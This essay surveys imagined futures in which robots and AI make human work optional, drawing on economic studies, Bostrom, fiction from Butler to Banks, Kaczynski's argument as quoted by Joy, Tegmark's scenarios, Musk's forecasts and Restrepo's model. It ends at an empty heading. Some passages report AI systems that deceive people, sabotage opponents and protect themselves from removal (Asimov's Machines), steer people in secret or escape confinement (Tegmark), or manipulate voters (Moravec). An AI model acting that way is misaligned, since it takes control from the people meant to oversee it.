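# Futures in which robots do what is needed and people are optional

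## What it means for people to be optional

Philosophers, economists, engineers and novelists have imagined futures in which robots and artificial intelligence (AI) do everything a society depends on, and people live, perhaps very well, without having to take part. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid robot, predicts that "work will be optional" within 10 to 20 years. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk Predicts a Future Where Work Is Optional and Money Obsolete?*, he compares optional work to growing vegetables at home when the shop sells them. Such futures differ from human extinction because people survive, and from an ordinary slump with mass unemployment because farms and factories run at full strength.

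People are *optional* in an activity when they are free to take part in it but it would go on as well without them. In a hospital where this was true of the staff, robots would lift, wash and operate on the patients, and AI systems would read the scans and make the diagnoses. The surgeons and nurses who used to work there could still come in to do part of an operation or sit with patients who want company. If they all stayed at home for a month, patients would recover as quickly and as often as before. No such hospital exists, though Musk has said that robots could outnumber human surgeons within a decade. A surgeon would be excluded rather than optional if the hospital locked her out, and needed if her absence would leave a patient worse off, even if she had freely chosen her profession.

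### How augmentation turns into replacement

At an earlier stage, the hospital presumably had a robot arm that steadied the surgeon's hand and software that marked the edges of the tumour for her. This is *augmentation*, which means using machines to extend what a person can do, whether the machines are worn, implanted or working alongside. In *replacement*, a machine does the whole task without a person. Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, make nearly the same distinction for office work, but call replacement "automation". Both patterns already occur with a single AI model, Anthropic's Claude. In the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), where businesses had built Claude into their own software, 77% of the transcripts showed automation and 12% showed augmentation. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the split was nearly even.

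Raisch and Krakowski argue that the line between augmentation and automation shifts over time. At the bank JP Morgan Chase, experienced personnel managers worked with an AI system for a year to find out which facts about a job candidate predicted later performance, and to remove biased predictors. This close augmentation produced criteria good enough to use without the managers, so the bank then automated the assessment.

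In that case somebody made a decision at the end, but the process can also finish without one. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a worker who divides her time among projects. Each project needs a fixed set-up time, and she then gives it whatever further attention is most productive. When the AI contributes nothing, she does everything herself. As the AI gets stronger, and if she judges its strength correctly, she takes on more projects and gives each one less time, until she gives only the set-up time. Each step is a success when measured by output, but her part in each project has shrunk to starting it, and if a machine later learns to do that too, it will have replaced her completely. In the hospital, a surgeon might stop stitching, then stop cutting and only watch, then watch four operating theatres at once, then just sign a form, without the hospital ever deciding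 to do without surgeons.

A person's part can also shrink because she gets worse at it. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) sets six conditions for calling a use of AI genuine augmentation. An organisation can check three of them when it installs the system: there must still be a gain after counting all the checking and repair work, people must keep meaningful control, and someone must answer for errors and know how to recover from them. The other three (learning, career pathways and a sense of purpose in the job) show up only over years. The tasks easiest to hand to an AI are high in volume, follow a set procedure and are easy to check, but junior staff develop their judgement by doing those same tasks. A workflow can therefore pass every check at the start and later stop augmenting anyone, even if its rules stay the same, because the people who approve the work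 can no longer recognise a mistake.

People may become optional without headcounts falling. Wu and colleagues cite labour statistics from Singapore in which 18.9% of firms reported redesigning roles because of AI and only 6.2% reported cutting staff. That is good news for employment, but these figures don't measure what the people in the redesigned roles still add.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) simulates the loss of skill across a whole society. Human capability stays above 0.80 while AI capability is below 0.80 on the model's scale, but falls to 0.594 when AI capability reaches 0.85, to 0.162 at 0.90 and to 0.045 at 0.95. These figures depend on the model's assumptions (including that AI can do about 70% of cognitive tasks in the professions, and that people feel moderate pressure to adopt what their peers adopt), so the threshold is not a forecast. The shape of the curve is more interesting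 than the threshold, because a society on the flat part would get little warning of the steep decline.

*Idempotent Equilibrium Analysis of Hybrid Workflow Allocation* (2025) models this kind of drift, in which tasks pass to machines one by one and never pass back, and proves, under its assumptions, that the process settles short of full automation. It also cites findings that workers want to keep certain tasks even where a machine could do them. But if people keep a task only because they like it, their work on it is optional. Whether the remaining people are needed depends on what would happen if they left.

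### Human contribution

*Human contribution* is the result with people and machines together minus the result with machines alone:

human contribution = result (people + machines) − result (machines alone)

People are optional in an activity where this number is zero or negative.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the hospital's AI alone gets 90 diagnoses in 100 right, and that doctors working with it get 94. The human contribution is +4. A better AI then gets 97 right alone, but doctors working with it get 96 because they sometimes overrule it when it is correct. The human contribution is now −1, even though the doctors and the AI together get more diagnoses right than before. It fell because it is measured against a better AI, not because the doctors became less competent.

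*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a related measure from information economics. It defines the marginal value of an AI's information, written v(A | H), as what that information adds to a decision given what the person already knows. For an expert this can be close to zero even when the AI is good, because she has already seen what it detects. The reverse measure, v(H | A), is what the person's knowledge adds to the machine's. A brilliant diagnostician adds nothing if the machine detects everything she would notice, while a middling one who knows the patient's family may add a lot. Free extra information never harms an ideal reasoner's decisions. Negative contributions arise because real people weigh the machine's advice badly, or because consulting them takes time.

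The subtraction has to remove people as a group. Any one nurse can call in sick without harm to the patients, but that shows only that the hospital has other nurses. The subtraction also has to be done separately for each kind of activity, since people can be optional in one and needed in another.

Producing goods is the simplest case, because one can count the goods. In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that if AIs do everything better and more cheaply than people, there is no demand for human labour, apart from some exceptions. People may still want more than they have, but they could not get it by working.

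Maintaining the machines is harder to judge, because people may contribute nothing on most days and a great deal on a few. Wu and colleagues count the ability to carry on when the system is unavailable as part of meaningful control. If a hospital's staff made no difference on 364 days of the year but kept the patients alive through a power failure on the other day, their contribution would be large, and a month-long test would probably miss it.

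Some decisions have measurable answers, and others depend on values. Whether a drug or an operation gives a patient the better chance can be measured, so the subtraction works for that decision. Whether a town's hospital should spend its money on heart surgery for the very old or on a clinic for children can't be settled this way until someone has said what counts as a good result. Even if a machine predicted the town's choice perfectly, the standard would still come from the town's values. This is why Wu and colleagues want human authority to stay strong where a task sets goals. Choosing the standard is also part of *agency*, the power of a person or a people to set ends, act on them and revise what has been decided. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that AI extends this power when it works as a tool and diminishes it when it acts as an agent in its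 own right.

Whether people are optional in caring for others depends on whether it matters who does the caring. Bostrom thinks an AI could raise a child so much better than its parents that they would slightly harm the child by insisting on doing it themselves. Cuthbertson reports this view in *AI and the meaning of life*, along with the exception of a child's drawing for its parents. A better drawing by a machine is no substitute, because the parents want one by their child. Much of nursing presumably divides the same way. A robot that turns a patient in bed without hurting her has done the job, but if she wants her husband beside her, a machine that holds her hand more skilfully is no replacement for him. If she came to prefer the machine's company, which Bostrom thinks is possible, people would be optional here too.

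### From post-scarcity to post-instrumental

Writers on the subject often arrange these futures as steps, each of which leaves fewer uses for human effort. Smith's *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* lists the steps in Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024). In a *post-scarcity* society, resources are abundant, but people still have to work to put them to use. In a *post-work* society, people don't need jobs, though effort may serve other ends, such as status or health. In the *post-instrumental* condition that follows, Bostrom writes, "human efforts are not needed for any practical purpose". Smith's example is Bill Gates, who doesn't need a job but still has to brush his teeth and go to the gym. In a post-instrumental world, he would have clean teeth and firm muscles without any effort.

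The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* calls a world where AI does all economically valuable work at almost no cost "post-scarcity", though on Smith's list that world is already post-work. The narrower sense of "post-scarcity" is more useful because it separates having plenty from not having to work for it.

Hammerton (2024), in a review of Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, explains two of Bostrom's terms. *Shallow redundancy* means that jobs are no longer needed, and *deep redundancy* means that nearly all effort, including exercise and learning, is no longer needed for practical purposes. Bostrom imagines tiny robots that condition the body during sleep, and AI-directed brain editing that installs a skill without study. The surgeons in the hospital are redundant in the shallow sense. A patient there who has to bend her new knee forty times a day is not yet redundant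 in the deep sense, because nobody can do it for her.

These steps measure how far human effort has lost its use. They don't cover who owns the machines or who gives them orders, and Smith complains that Bostrom mostly neglects class.

### Four questions to ask of any such future

Other writers have sorted futures by power and comfort instead. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises twelve from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In one, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans much as a zoo keeps animals. In another, a hidden AI makes people happy while they believe they run their own affairs. Globaia's *How It Could Go* charts 26 futures by human control and wellbeing, and reports that most involve giving up control. The chart covers only futures people have thought to describe, so it doesn't show how likely that outcome is. Adding survival and usefulness to the two axes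 gives four questions to ask about any such future: are people alive, are they provided for, are they needed, and are they in control?

Three imagined worlds show that an answer to one of these does not settle the others.

In the commune, machines grow the food, nurse the sick and repair one another. Elected assemblies tell the machines what to do and can reverse any instruction. The assemblies intend to keep this control, although the machines would govern just as well alone, even by the assemblies' own standards.

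In the preserve, an AI administration keeps everyone healthy and entertained. Nobody can change its rules or turn it off.

In the repair town, machines run the mines and the courts but cannot repair their own worn joints. People repair the joints in return for food, but they never get quite enough.

| World | Alive? | Provided for? | Needed? | In control? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The commune | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
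| The preserve | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The repair town | Yes | Barely | Yes | No |

The people of the commune govern without being needed. Their instructions take effect, but things would go no worse without them. The people of the repair town are indispensable, as slaves and serfs often were, but this has brought them neither comfort nor power. One could also imagine a world in which the owners of the machines have everything and the rest, no longer useful to anyone, go hungry. Everyone in the preserve is alive, but some would still call it an *existential catastrophe*, a term that covers both extinction and a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

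### What is in dispute

Writers disagree on whether such a future is likely. Musk's dates are at the optimistic end. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Elon Musk*, from August 2026, says humanoid robots are nowhere near ready for real-world use. The economist Ioana Marinescu, cited by Deccan Chronicle, points out that AI software is getting cheaper fast while robots remain costly, specialised and slow to deploy. If she is right, doctors could become optional while hospitals still need porters. In the same article, the labour economist Samuel Solomon adds that technology will shape the outcome but so will public policy, which matters most for whether people are provided for.

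They also disagree on whether it would be a loss. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes a hope that AI will take over tedious jobs and free people for better things, and a worry that it will take the tasks people find fulfilling. It cites a recent American poll in which 67% of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Bostrom is hopeful even about the post-instrumental condition, though he thinks it may require people to give up some of their present values. The two sides disagree partly because they have different futures in mind. Chan and colleagues distinguish a world where work is available but unnecessary from one where there is none, and a person might reasonably want the first and dread the second. A person might likewise want the commune and dread the preserve, though nobody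 is needed in either.

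## Essays and fiction that describe such futures

Novelists and essayists have been describing such futures since at least the 1870s. Their scenarios are evidence, but limited evidence. To describe a future in any detail, an author has to decide what the machines do, what the people do all day and why the arrangement doesn't collapse, and a reader can then check whether the answers fit together. Authors mostly agree about the machines but disagree about why the arrangement doesn't collapse. Their answer to that question usually decides whether they dread the future or look forward to it.

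### Dependence on the machines

Samuel Butler set his novel *Erewhon* (1872) in a remote country where, centuries earlier, a scholar had written a book arguing that machines were evolving far faster than animals ever had and would eventually rule mankind. His side won a long civil war, and the Erewhonians destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

Butler spends three chapters on the scholar's reasoning. People already stoke engines, repair them and build new ones, so machines depend on people to reproduce, as clover depends on bees. People do this without being ordered to, because anyone who neglects to improve his machines falls behind his competitors. The servant therefore becomes the master by steps too small to notice. The scholar thinks that nearly everyone would now die within six weeks if people lost every tool and garment. He expects the machines to treat people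 kindly, because machines will still need stokers and mechanics. These people would be in much the same position as the inhabitants of the repair town, with work that matters but no power.

A second Erewhonian writer replies that a machine is only a limb carried outside the body, so a man with a spade has a longer forearm. Butler considered both replacement and augmentation, and he didn't tell his readers which writer to believe. The chapters are satire, and he was probably also being satirical in an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, where he said that people would be better off as the machines' domestic animals than in their present wild state.

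In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where a Machine that no longer needs stokers provides food, music, baths and medical care at the press of a button. They hardly ever meet. They spend their days talking over screens and giving one another short lectures, and they have come to find direct experience distasteful. A Mending Apparatus repairs the Machine. Officials remain, but each understands only his own duties, and nobody understands the whole. The authorities punish rebels by putting them out on the surface, where the air is supposed to kill them.

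Then the Mending Apparatus itself breaks down. The music goes wrong first, then the bathwater begins to stink and the beds fail to appear. People complain about each fault and then get used to it. When the Machine finally stops, everyone in the underground cities dies, leaving only some exiles on the surface. The story is an extreme version of the hospital whose staff matter only during a power failure. A few good mechanics would have been invaluable on the day of the breakdown, but there were none because people had been optional for so long.

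Forster meant the future in "The Machine Stops" as a disaster, and later called the story a reaction to one of H. G. Wells's early heavens. The machine breaks down in the story, but Forster doesn't argue that such a machine would. If it had kept running, his complaint would have to rest on the life people lead under it. One character, Kuno, makes that complaint by walking up and down outside his room until his legs are strong again, because he wants to know from his own body what "near" and "far" mean.

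### Government by well-meaning machines

In Isaac Asimov's *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), four Machines plan the world's economy, one for each region. People still work in the factories and hold office, but they act on the Machines' recommendations. War, unemployment and famine have disappeared. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, worries about small errors, such as a surplus of steel, a canal behind schedule and a shortfall at a mercury mine. He asks the robot psychologist Susan Calvin what has gone wrong, though the Machines have not broken down.

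In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", Susan Calvin concludes that the Machines running the world economy are making errors deliberately. Asimov's robots obey a law against harming human beings, and the Machines have extended it to humanity as a whole. Some managers belong to a movement that opposes the Machines, and they have been ignoring the Machines' advice. The Machines expected this and let just enough go wrong for those managers to lose their influence. Removing the Machines would harm humanity, so they are obliged to protect themselves. Nobody can check their reasoning, because people designed them with the help of earlier calculating machines, which were themselves designed with the help of still earlier ones.

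Byerley finds this horrible and Calvin finds it wonderful. She tells him that mankind never had a say in its future, because economic and social forces it didn't understand always determined it. Asimov gives her nearly the last word, but her reply addresses only part of agency. People hurt by a slump can learn what causes slumps and change the rules, as they have sometimes done. In Asimov's world, anybody who seriously tries to change the rules is gently removed from his job and never finds out why.

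Iain M. Banks wrote about a happier version in a series of novels that began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987). The Culture is a civilisation spread among giant starships and artificial worlds run by superintelligent machines called Minds. It has no money and hardly any laws. People study, travel, play games, fall in love, change their bodies and throw parties. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994) gives a political explanation for why the arrangement lasts. A ship or habitat that can supply all its own needs is hard to bully, and people who dislike how things are done can leave. When the Culture went to war, a faction that disagreed left. The arrangement also depends heavily on the goodwill of the Minds, which Banks explains less fully.

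Banks was fond of the Culture, but he didn't hide the objections to it. The hero of *Consider Phlebas* fights against the Culture because he won't accept a society that machines run. In an appendix to the same book, Banks writes that the one desire the Culture couldn't satisfy at home was "the urge not to feel useless", which is why it sends people out to help less fortunate civilisations. In *Look to Windward* (2000), a composer asks the Mind that runs his world whether it could write music as good as his, and it says it could. When he asks why he should bother composing, the Mind replies that mountaineers still spend days climbing to a summit, even though they may find people there who flew up for a picnic.

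### Who owns the robots

Marshall Brain, who founded the website HowStuffWorks, described two contrasting societies in *Manna* (2003). The first is the United States, where a hamburger chain installs a program called Manna that tells each worker through a headset what to do next, down to individual movements. The program replaces the managers first. Other companies adopt it and connect their copies, so a worker fired by one company can't find a job anywhere. Later, robots' vision becomes good enough for them to take over the remaining jobs. The owners keep the proceeds, and the unemployed live in cheap dormitories with free meals, where robots turn back anyone who tries to leave.

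The second society is a settlement in Australia with equally good robots, which its members own in common. Every member gets the same weekly allowance of credits and can have nearly anything the robots can make. People spend their time designing things, learning and enjoying themselves. Common ownership helps sustain this arrangement, as do the lack of anonymity and the implants people carry, which let automatic referees stop a crime before it happens.

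Brain plainly prefers Australia, and in essays of the same period he urged paying every citizen an income. Comparing the two halves of the story is useful because the machines are nearly the same in both, so the difference in how people live has to come from ownership and rules. The comparison is imperfect because an American reader might object to the implants as much as to the dormitories. The settlement also began by selling shares. The narrator gets in because his father bought shares years earlier, and most people in the dormitory have none.

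In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) asks how ordinary people might share in the robots' output without having bought shares, and he treats this as a problem of where money goes. People who lose their jobs in farming and manufacturing can at first earn a living by serving or amusing others. This works only as long as many of their customers still earn wages in the industries that make food and goods. Once robots run those industries, the wages stop, and because robots don't buy services, money piles up in the companies. In the extreme case, warehouses fill with goods that nobody can pay for.

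The owners are an exception, since they still draw dividends. Everyone else might live by selling them services, as tradesmen once lived by selling to the gentry. Moravec doubts that a majority with votes and plenty of spare time would put up with this. He expects them to tax the robot companies and pay the money out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. He also mentions the engineer James Albus's proposal from the early 1980s to give every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Moravec describes the result as the "long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

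He thinks people would cope well with it. His examples are the rich oil states of the Gulf, where foreign labourers do the work robots would do, and hunter-gatherers, who in a good climate could collect several days' food in an afternoon. People would spend their time with children and friends, and would split into "tribes" with customs they chose themselves.

Moravec gives more thought than most authors to keeping the arrangement stable:

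- Only human beings can vote, so they write the tax laws.
- The companies' own software contains the law, in the manner of Asimov's robots, so that they have no wish to cheat.
- Law-abiding companies have to act together against one that goes wrong, and anti-trust rules split up any that grow too large.
- A tribe that taxes too heavily drives the companies away, which teaches it moderation.
- Anyone who wants to become a superintelligent machine must give up his legal rights and leave the Earth.

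Moravec's own description shows a gap in these safeguards. Because the companies compete for human customers, they develop ever more accurate models of human psychology, and he expects them to steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". The customers are also the voters, so the companies could presumably influence how they vote as well.

The retirement is also only a stage. In space, former companies and former humans, whom Moravec calls Exes, redesign themselves without limit and sometimes absorb one another. People who wait too long to leave Earth and join them may be absorbed when they arrive. Moravec is enthusiastic about this future, which he sees as humanity's children outgrowing their parents.

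Charles Rubin attacked that enthusiasm in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003), where he calls Moravec and his allies "extinctionists". Moravec holds that a person is a pattern that could survive a move from a brain to a machine. Rubin replies that a machine with a perfect memory, different senses and far faster thought would have about as much in common with him as he has with the baby he once was, so there is no "we" who would enjoy the machine's life. He argues that the attractions of that life, such as perfect health and immortality, appeal to creatures who fall ill and die, and a robot may not value them at all. He adds that nothing in the theory of evolution obliges people to make way for a successor.

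Most of this doesn't apply to the pensioners on Earth, since they keep their bodies, but another of Rubin's objections does. Moravec expects the machines to treat people as parents, and Rubin asks why "prey" isn't the likelier word, given that moral restraint grew out of a biological nature that machines won't share. Moravec would have to answer with the laws in the companies' software, which he says stop being effective in space. Rubin sides with Butler's scholar, who thought people might need to act before the machines show what they can do. He also doubts that a world without work is desirable, and tells a Jewish story about a pious carter whose wish for the World to Come is to go on being a carter.

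### The passage that Bill Joy quoted

A passage that the magazine *Wired* printed in April 2000 deals with both dependence on machines and ownership of them. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who reveals only on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski wrote it. Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor known as the Unabomber, killed three people and wounded many more with bombs over 17 years.

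Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, calls Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter, and Joy felt he could easily have been the next target. He still quoted the passage because he saw some merit in its reasoning, and because calling its author a Luddite didn't answer it.

Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people, so no human work is necessary. Then either the machines make all their own decisions, or people keep control over them.

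If the machines decide, he says, nobody can guess what they will do, and the human race is at their mercy. He doesn't suggest that people would hand over power on purpose or that machines would seize it. He describes a drift:

1. Society and its problems grow more complex, and machines grow more intelligent.
2. People let machines make more of the decisions, because the machines' decisions bring better results.
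3. The decisions that keep the system running become too complex for people to make intelligently.
4. At that point the machines are in effective control.
5. People can't switch them off, because they depend on them so heavily that it would amount to suicide.

Butler's scholar had already described the early steps, and Asimov's Calvin lives in a world that has reached the fourth. More recent writers call a similar process *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence step by step as machines take over the roles that gave it to them. The move from the third step to the fourth is the doubtful one. A patient who can't follow her surgeon's reasoning can still refuse the operation, compare the surgeon's record with others' or go to a different hospital. People who couldn't make the decisions themselves might keep control in the same way, if they had rival machines to choose from and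 could tell good results from bad. Kaczynski doesn't consider this possibility, though his fifth step suggests it might fail, because having several machines to choose from helps people little if they can't leave any of them.

In Kaczynski's second case, people keep control, but the average man may control only his own car or computer, while a tiny elite controls the large systems. Kaczynski says this is already how things are, except that better technology will give the elite more power over the masses, whose work will no longer be needed. A ruthless elite might kill them, while a more humane one might use propaganda or biological methods to lower the birth rate until they die out.

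Kaczynski writes that an elite of soft-hearted liberals would keep the people it no longer needed. Everyone would have enough to eat, a healthy upbringing and a wholesome hobby, and anyone who became dissatisfied would get "treatment". He thinks such a life would be so purposeless that the elite would have to alter people, biologically or psychologically, to remove their need for what he calls the power process, which is setting a goal, making a real effort towards it and reaching it largely on one's own. The altered people might be happy, he says, but they would not be free, and they would have the status of domestic animals.

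The argument is weaker here because it assumes that a small elite will control the large systems. Moravec's voters and Brain's Australians illustrate a third case, in which the public controls the systems. These examples may not be realistic, but Kaczynski's only reason for ruling them out is his claim that an elite is in charge today. His two cases may also merge, because an elite that takes the machines' advice to get better results is on the second step of the drift and could end up as dependent as everyone else.

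Joy set a passage from Moravec's later book *Robot* beside Kaczynski's. Moravec compares people to the marsupials of South America, nearly all of which died out when better-adapted mammals arrived from the north. In a completely free market, he writes, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people couldn't afford to live. Governments could prevent this by taxing the robots, perhaps for a long while. So even on Moravec's account, people would have to keep winning the pension politically, because abundance alone wouldn't provide it.

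Joy took these passages to his friend Danny Hillis, who had co-founded a supercomputer company. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He was answering Kurzweil's prediction that people will merge with robots, but his reply also applies to the drift Kaczynski described. It reasonably answers the fear of a sudden shock, but not the fear of losing control, because people would lose control by getting used to each step.

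### Tegmark's menu of futures

Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) divides Kaczynski's two cases into twelve scenarios. Humanity goes extinct or is replaced in three of them, people ban or abandon advanced technology in two, and people live alongside very capable machines in the other seven.

| Scenario | How people live | What keeps it stable | Weak point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Libertarian utopia | On their property, in zones of their own | AIs respect property rights | The AIs may see no reason to go on doing so |
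| Benevolent dictator | In regions devoted to art, religion, games and so on | One AI enforces the rules everywhere | Nobody can shape society, and little is left to strive for |
| Egalitarian utopia | On a guaranteed income, sharing designs freely | Abundance without private property | Somebody may build a superintelligence |
| Gatekeeper | Much as in the egalitarian utopia | One AI prevents the building of any other superintelligence | It may hold back technology for ever |
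| Protector god | Believing that they are in charge | A hidden AI steers events | It must allow some suffering to stay hidden |
| Enslaved god | On the inventions of an AI they control | People keep the AI confined | It may escape, or its controllers may misuse it |
| Zookeeper | As the AI's captives | The AI chooses to keep some of them | They are miserable |

Tegmark doesn't recommend any of these futures; he finds fault with each and asks readers which they would prefer. In four of the seven (the libertarian utopia, the benevolent dictator, the protector god and the zookeeper), people depend on an AI keeping goals that suit them. The egalitarian utopia and the enslaved god leave people in charge, but both are vulnerable to a single group that breaks the rules.

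### Elon Musk's forecast

Elon Musk predicted that work will be optional when he was asked about the long-term effects of AI and robots at the U.S.-Saudi Investment Forum, held at the Kennedy Center in Washington on 19 November 2025. Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades* (2025) quotes his reply. He was unsure what "long term" meant ("maybe it's 10, 20 years") and compared future work to sports or a video game. He added that growing vegetables is much more trouble than buying them, but some people like doing it.

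The comparison fits the word "optional" well, because the household eats whether or not anyone gardens. But it doesn't explain where the person who goes to the shop gets her money. Musk said on the same occasion that money would eventually stop being relevant, though power, electricity and mass would still be limited. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be* that Musk takes the idea of a world without money from Banks's Culture novels. Musk has also spoken of a "universal high income" without explaining how it would work. In the Culture, the Minds make sure everyone has enough, but Musk expects Tesla and other companies to sell the robots, so his future depends on the questions about ownership that Brain and Moravec tried to answer.

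Musk has repeated the forecast several times. Fortune (2025) reported that he used the garden comparison again on Nikhil Kamath's podcast at the end of November. On 22 January 2026, he discussed the forecast in Davos with Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript (2026), Musk predicted more robots than people, and so many goods and services that people would run out of things to ask for. When Fink asked what would become of human purpose, Musk answered that nothing is perfect, and that "you can't have work that has to be done and amazing abundance for all". He argued that if some work has to be done and only some people can do it, abundance can't reach everyone. That doesn't quite follow, because a society could be very rich and still need each person to work two hours a week.

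Musk's most recent prediction is milder. At a White House event with Donald Trump on 29 September 2026, he again predicted a universal high income, but compared AI with the machines that replaced human calculators. Gulf News' *Elon Musk* quotes him as saying, "Jobs are going to change." The newspaper took him to mean that demand for human labour could stay strong during the transition.

Musk has a large financial interest in people believing the forecast. Rogelberg reports that Musk wants 80% of Tesla's value to come from its humanoid robot, Optimus. Antena 3's *Secretul din spatele lui Optimus, robotul care ar putea schimba lumea*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that his pay package gives him ten years to raise Tesla's value to 8.5 trillion dollars and sell at least a million robots, among other goals. If he meets them all, he could earn about a trillion dollars. The same report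 says that engineers have often steered the robot remotely at public appearances, and that some Tesla staff doubt its usefulness in factories.

Tesla began making Optimus on a production line in Fremont, California, in October 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026), Musk warned investors that output would grow slowly at first, and set a target of 20,000 robots a week, or about a million a year, by the end of 2027. In Davos he had spoken of billions of robots. At that rate, the first billion would take about a thousand years. His timetable therefore requires production to keep multiplying for a decade or more after Tesla meets its target, perhaps because robots build the robots.

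### What a story can show

A scenario can show that a future is coherent. Moravec's pension scheme is a possible counterexample to the belief that people without jobs must be poor, as Brain's dormitories are to the belief that abundant robots will make everyone free. But a scenario can only rebut claims that something is impossible, and it is only as convincing as its least plausible step. A novelist can also hide a weak step by stipulating it, as Banks does when he makes the Minds kind and Forster does when he makes the Mending Apparatus fail.

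Stories can also show what is at stake by putting a particular person into such a future. Kaczynski's kept population has wholesome hobbies, and Musk says that work will be like sport or a video game. The outward facts are nearly the same, but Kaczynski describes people kept like farm animals, while Musk describes something like a holiday. Banks's composer makes their disagreement easier to see. He has everything he needs and nobody has altered his mind, but he still wants to know whether his symphony matters if a machine could have written it.

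No story can show that its future is likely, but a good one can make that future seem more likely than it is. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983, people judged a flood that drowned a thousand Americans to be less probable than a California earthquake that caused such a flood. The earthquake and flood together can't be more probable than the flood alone, because every such earthquake includes such a flood. The added cause only made the flood easier to imagine, and a novel adds hundreds of such details.

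The similarity between these writers' futures is also weak evidence that such a future will happen, because they read one another. Forster was answering Wells, Moravec borrowed Asimov's laws, Joy found Kaczynski's argument in Kurzweil's book, and Musk got his idea of a world without money from Banks. Several of them may describe the same growing dependence on machines only because it makes a good story.

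Moravec expected general-purpose robots in factories, warehouses and some homes between 2000 and 2010, and robots with the abilities of a monkey in the 2020s. By TechRadar's assessment, the general-purpose robots are well overdue. Moravec's reasoning about wages, taxes and votes doesn't depend on these dates.

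## Economic models of production that does not depend on people

Moravec made an economic argument about wages, taxes and votes, though he told it as a story. Economists make the same kind of argument with equations, which require them to write down their assumptions. A reader who dislikes the conclusion can then look for the assumption that produced it.

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who studies automation, developed the most direct model of an economy that doesn't need people. In *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), he examines what happens to growth and wages in the long run once machines can do every kind of work. He discloses that he has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, could profit from the future he describes. That connection is a reason to examine his premises closely, although anyone can check his proofs.

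### Two premises and an equation

Restrepo's first premise is that somebody develops *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work, with robots for the physical part. He treats AGI as a way to turn *compute* into work. Compute is the computing capacity available to run AI systems, measured in operations per second. His second premise is that compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit. For physical work, he counts energy as part of compute and assumes that AI systems can control whatever machinery the job requires, though today's robots fall far short of this.

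For each kind of work, he then writes:

X = L + Q/α

X is the amount of work done and L is the amount people do, counting what one person does in a given period as one unit. Q is the compute assigned to the work, and α is the compute needed to match one person. If matching one nurse takes 5 units of compute, 20 nurses and 50 units of compute do as much nursing as 30 nurses. Where nobody knows how to make a machine do the work, α is infinite and extra compute adds nothing. AGI makes α finite for every kind of work, though α may still be too large for a machine to be worth using.

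The plus sign is a strong claim, because it implies that enough compute can replace any person. Restrepo defends it by imagining a system that matches the best therapists in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. He doubts that many people would still insist on a human therapist. This is convincing for a patient who wants to get better, but less so for one who wants a particular person, such as her husband, beside her.

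Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's paper, give athletes as another exception, since spectators pay to watch human struggle. They also show that most of the paper's results would hold under the weaker premise that machines can do some set of tasks that is enough, by itself, for output to grow without limit. People could therefore become unnecessary for growth while machines still could not replace athletes.

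### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo divides all work into two kinds. Work is a *bottleneck* if output can grow without limit only if the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, does too. Work is *supplementary* if output can grow without limit while the amount of the work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds.

His examples of bottlenecks include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science, making decisions, delivering goods and keeping order. Supplementary work might include crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges, and he adds that it may include academic economics. He offers these only as illustrations, because the boundary depends on what people in the future want. Judges are a doubtful case, since an economy that can't settle contract disputes might well stop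 growing. The labels concern growth and don't measure how much people value the work.

Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may go on doing some of it beside them. Suppose that repairing power lines is a bottleneck and that only people do it:

1. The number of repairers can't exceed the population, so the amount of repair work has a ceiling.
2. Total output has no ceiling, because compute alone can do every kind of work and there is more of it each year.
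3. By the definition of a bottleneck, the value of one more repair must then rise without limit.
4. The value of one more unit of compute used elsewhere doesn't rise, because compute keeps getting more plentiful.
5. At some point a repair is worth more than the compute needed to do it, and somebody assigns compute to repairs.

Step 3 fails for supplementary work. The price of a hand-thrown pot, for example, may never rise high enough to justify the compute needed to make it. Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that, for this reason, much of today's work will never be automated. The headline *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents this possibility as a prediction.

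### Comparative advantage

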